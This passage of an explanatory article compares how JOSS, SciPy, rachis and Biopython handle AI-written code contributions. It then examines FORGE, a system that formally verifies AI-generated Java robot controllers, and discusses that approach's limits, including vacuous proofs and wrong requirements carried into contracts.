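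Journals and software projects face a different decision because they have to judge strangers' code with few people to do it. Four of them have reached different answers: the Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS), which publishes short papers about research software; SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific calculations; Biopython, a Python library for biology; and the rachis team, which develops QIIME 2, a platform for studying microbial communities.

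| | AI-written code | What people must do | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOSS | Allowed | Review, modify and validate all of it, and make the main design decisions | Tools, versions, where and how the authors used them |
| SciPy | Allowed, but an agent may not submit it autonomously | Understand and explain what they submit | Tools, how contributors used them and which parts are AI-generated |
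| rachis | Allowed, under a draft policy adapted from SciPy's | Two people must understand the code before it goes in | Required for plugins the team distributes |
| Biopython | Banned, under a proposed policy | Write the contribution without generative AI | None needed under a ban |

Under JOSS's policy, an incomplete or inaccurate disclosure can lead to rejection or a report to the author's institution. Smith (2026) explains in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that the journal used to ask for roughly three months of developer time as a sign of scholarly effort. Because AI can produce the same code in days or hours, JOSS now looks for research impact, thoughtful design, tests and a history of open development. A project developed in private needs at least six months of public history before submission.

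That waiting period measures commitment and gives other people time to find faults, but it isn't evidence that the results are correct, because an incorrect program that nobody tests can meet the requirement by waiting. A correct program written last week still has to wait. In *Journal of Open Source Software*, a Fortran forum discussion that vmagnin opened, one developer thought good software would meet most of the criteria anyway, but saw the required development history as a barrier for academic projects. rOpenSci, which reviews packages for the statistical language R, kept its scope unchanged. Its *Software Review in the Era of AI* (2026) explains that its first policy updates are not meant to restrict AI use.

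Part of the case for allowing AI is that the tools have become useful. In the discussion of j-bowhay's *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*, a supporter argued that they had recently gone from hit-and-miss to mostly correct, but wanted a policy because low-quality submissions were increasing. SciPy's *AI Policy* holds the contributor responsible and rejects any submission without a disclosure. According to rachis' *Announcing a draft AI policy*, agents could help the team handle more requests, but code review is probably its biggest bottleneck. The team is starting with side projects and small utilities, where errors do little damage.

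Peter Cock, a Biopython maintainer, has argued for a ban on generative AI contributions. *Generative AI policy for contributions to Biopython* (Cock, 2026) reports that AI-assisted submissions generally take more work to review than human ones, and that their long descriptions are exhausting to read. Biopython labels some easy problems as "good first issues" so that newcomers can learn by solving them. Within a week of Cock adding the label to an old issue, two submissions arrived that were probably AI-generated. Maintainers lose part of the reward of their work, mentoring newcomers, if the newcomer only relays messages to an agent.

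Legal and ethical doubts also matter. Cock raised moral and environmental objections in *Thoughts on generative AI contributions as an Open Source project maintainer* (2025). In *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*, a SciPy contributor opposed all use of generative AI, citing pending lawsuits and the care the project takes over copyright. The *AI Policy* of FiPy, a program for solving differential equations, doesn't ban AI but rejects "extractive contributions", which take much more effort from reviewers than from the contributor.

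A ban is hard to enforce because maintainers often can't tell who wrote the code. Dalke (2026), in the Biopython discussion, replied that the same is true of code copied without permission. Projects forbid such copying, accept that some people will break the rule, and remove any copied code they find. Another participant, hilmar, called the policy an interesting experiment in how such rules affect a project's survival. As of 2 July 2026, other maintainers had not yet approved the ban.

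The strict and permissive projects disagree about who may write the code, but all four rule out code that no person understands. Their policies protect reviewers' time, the project's legal position and its community. Someone who wants to know whether a program's numbers are right still has to look at its tests.

Advice for individual scientists is less strict. In *Responsible use of AI in research software*, a guide from the Software Sustainability Institute, Edmunds asks for scrutiny, disclosure and accountability. Edmunds says scientists should state their use of AI, and what humans reviewed, in the project's README, at the top of the relevant modules and in any paper. Edmunds also suggests keeping code of doubtful reliability or origin for personal projects, which matches the first row of the table. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026)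 is a guide for environmental scientists.

### Can a formal proof supply the evidence?

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A formal proof can show that code meets a written specification for every input the specification allows, and a computer can check each step of the proof. This makes formal proof very attractive for safety-critical code.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (June 2026) described FORGE, a system that applies formal proof to vibe-coded Java. A developer supplies written requirements, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program in a restricted style. FORGE converts the code into mathematical models, which three established tools check. Dafny checks whether individual steps meet their contracts, FDR4 checks whether the whole system can get stuck or loop internally forever, and Isabelle checks properties that must hold in every state. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction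 for the next attempt, so the developer never has to read the models.

Wei and colleagues tried it on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle, and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The programs were 221 to 618 lines long.

| Feedback to the model | Runs | Runs that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 15 | 15 |
| None, one attempt only | 30 | 0 |
| Compilation and conversion only | 15 | 0 |

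With full feedback, every run succeeded within two or three attempts. The last row is the best evidence that the proof tools mattered, because its 15 programs compiled and converted cleanly but still failed at least one of those tools. The result for single attempts sounds worse than it is, because all ten programs for the chemical detector failed to compile and all ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word in the checking tools.

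A failed proof doesn't always mean the code is dangerous. In one case, only the Isabelle check failed, because a robot's final state had no operation left to perform, and Wei and colleagues describe the behaviour as benign. Fifteen successes are a small sample and, even if the runs were independent, would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18 per cent.

A proof can succeed without showing anything about the software. With FORGE's early templates, the tools sometimes had to prove only that "true" is true, which they did immediately. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates and added an audit that rejects such proofs. Anyone shown a proof should therefore ask exactly what statement was proved, just as they would ask what a passing test compares.

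The proofs also apply to models extracted from the Java code, and nobody has proved that the extraction preserves the code's meaning. FORGE derives the Dafny contracts from the code too. If a robot is required to stop two metres from an obstacle but the AI writes 0.2 metres, the wrong distance could end up in the contract, and the proof would then confirm that the robot stops at 0.2 metres. A separate check confirms that some part of the code is marked as implementing each requirement, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the implementation is right.

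The results are presented as evidence towards certification, which would also require qualified tools, independent review and validation of the requirements. Proof suits small controllers with a few clearly defined states, such as one that shuts off a pump. FORGE doesn't handle systems that mix such states with continuous physics, so it couldn't check a finite-element program.

Even with better proof tools, someone would still have to check the specification against real conditions. Somebody could prove that a function returns 6Fx/(bh²), within rounding error, for every bracket in its range. This would be stronger verification than any number of test runs, but it wouldn't be validation. The supplier specified a load of 200 newtons for the hospital bracket. If a visitor leans on the monitor and the load reaches 600 newtons, the strip will bend permanently, even though the program met its specification.
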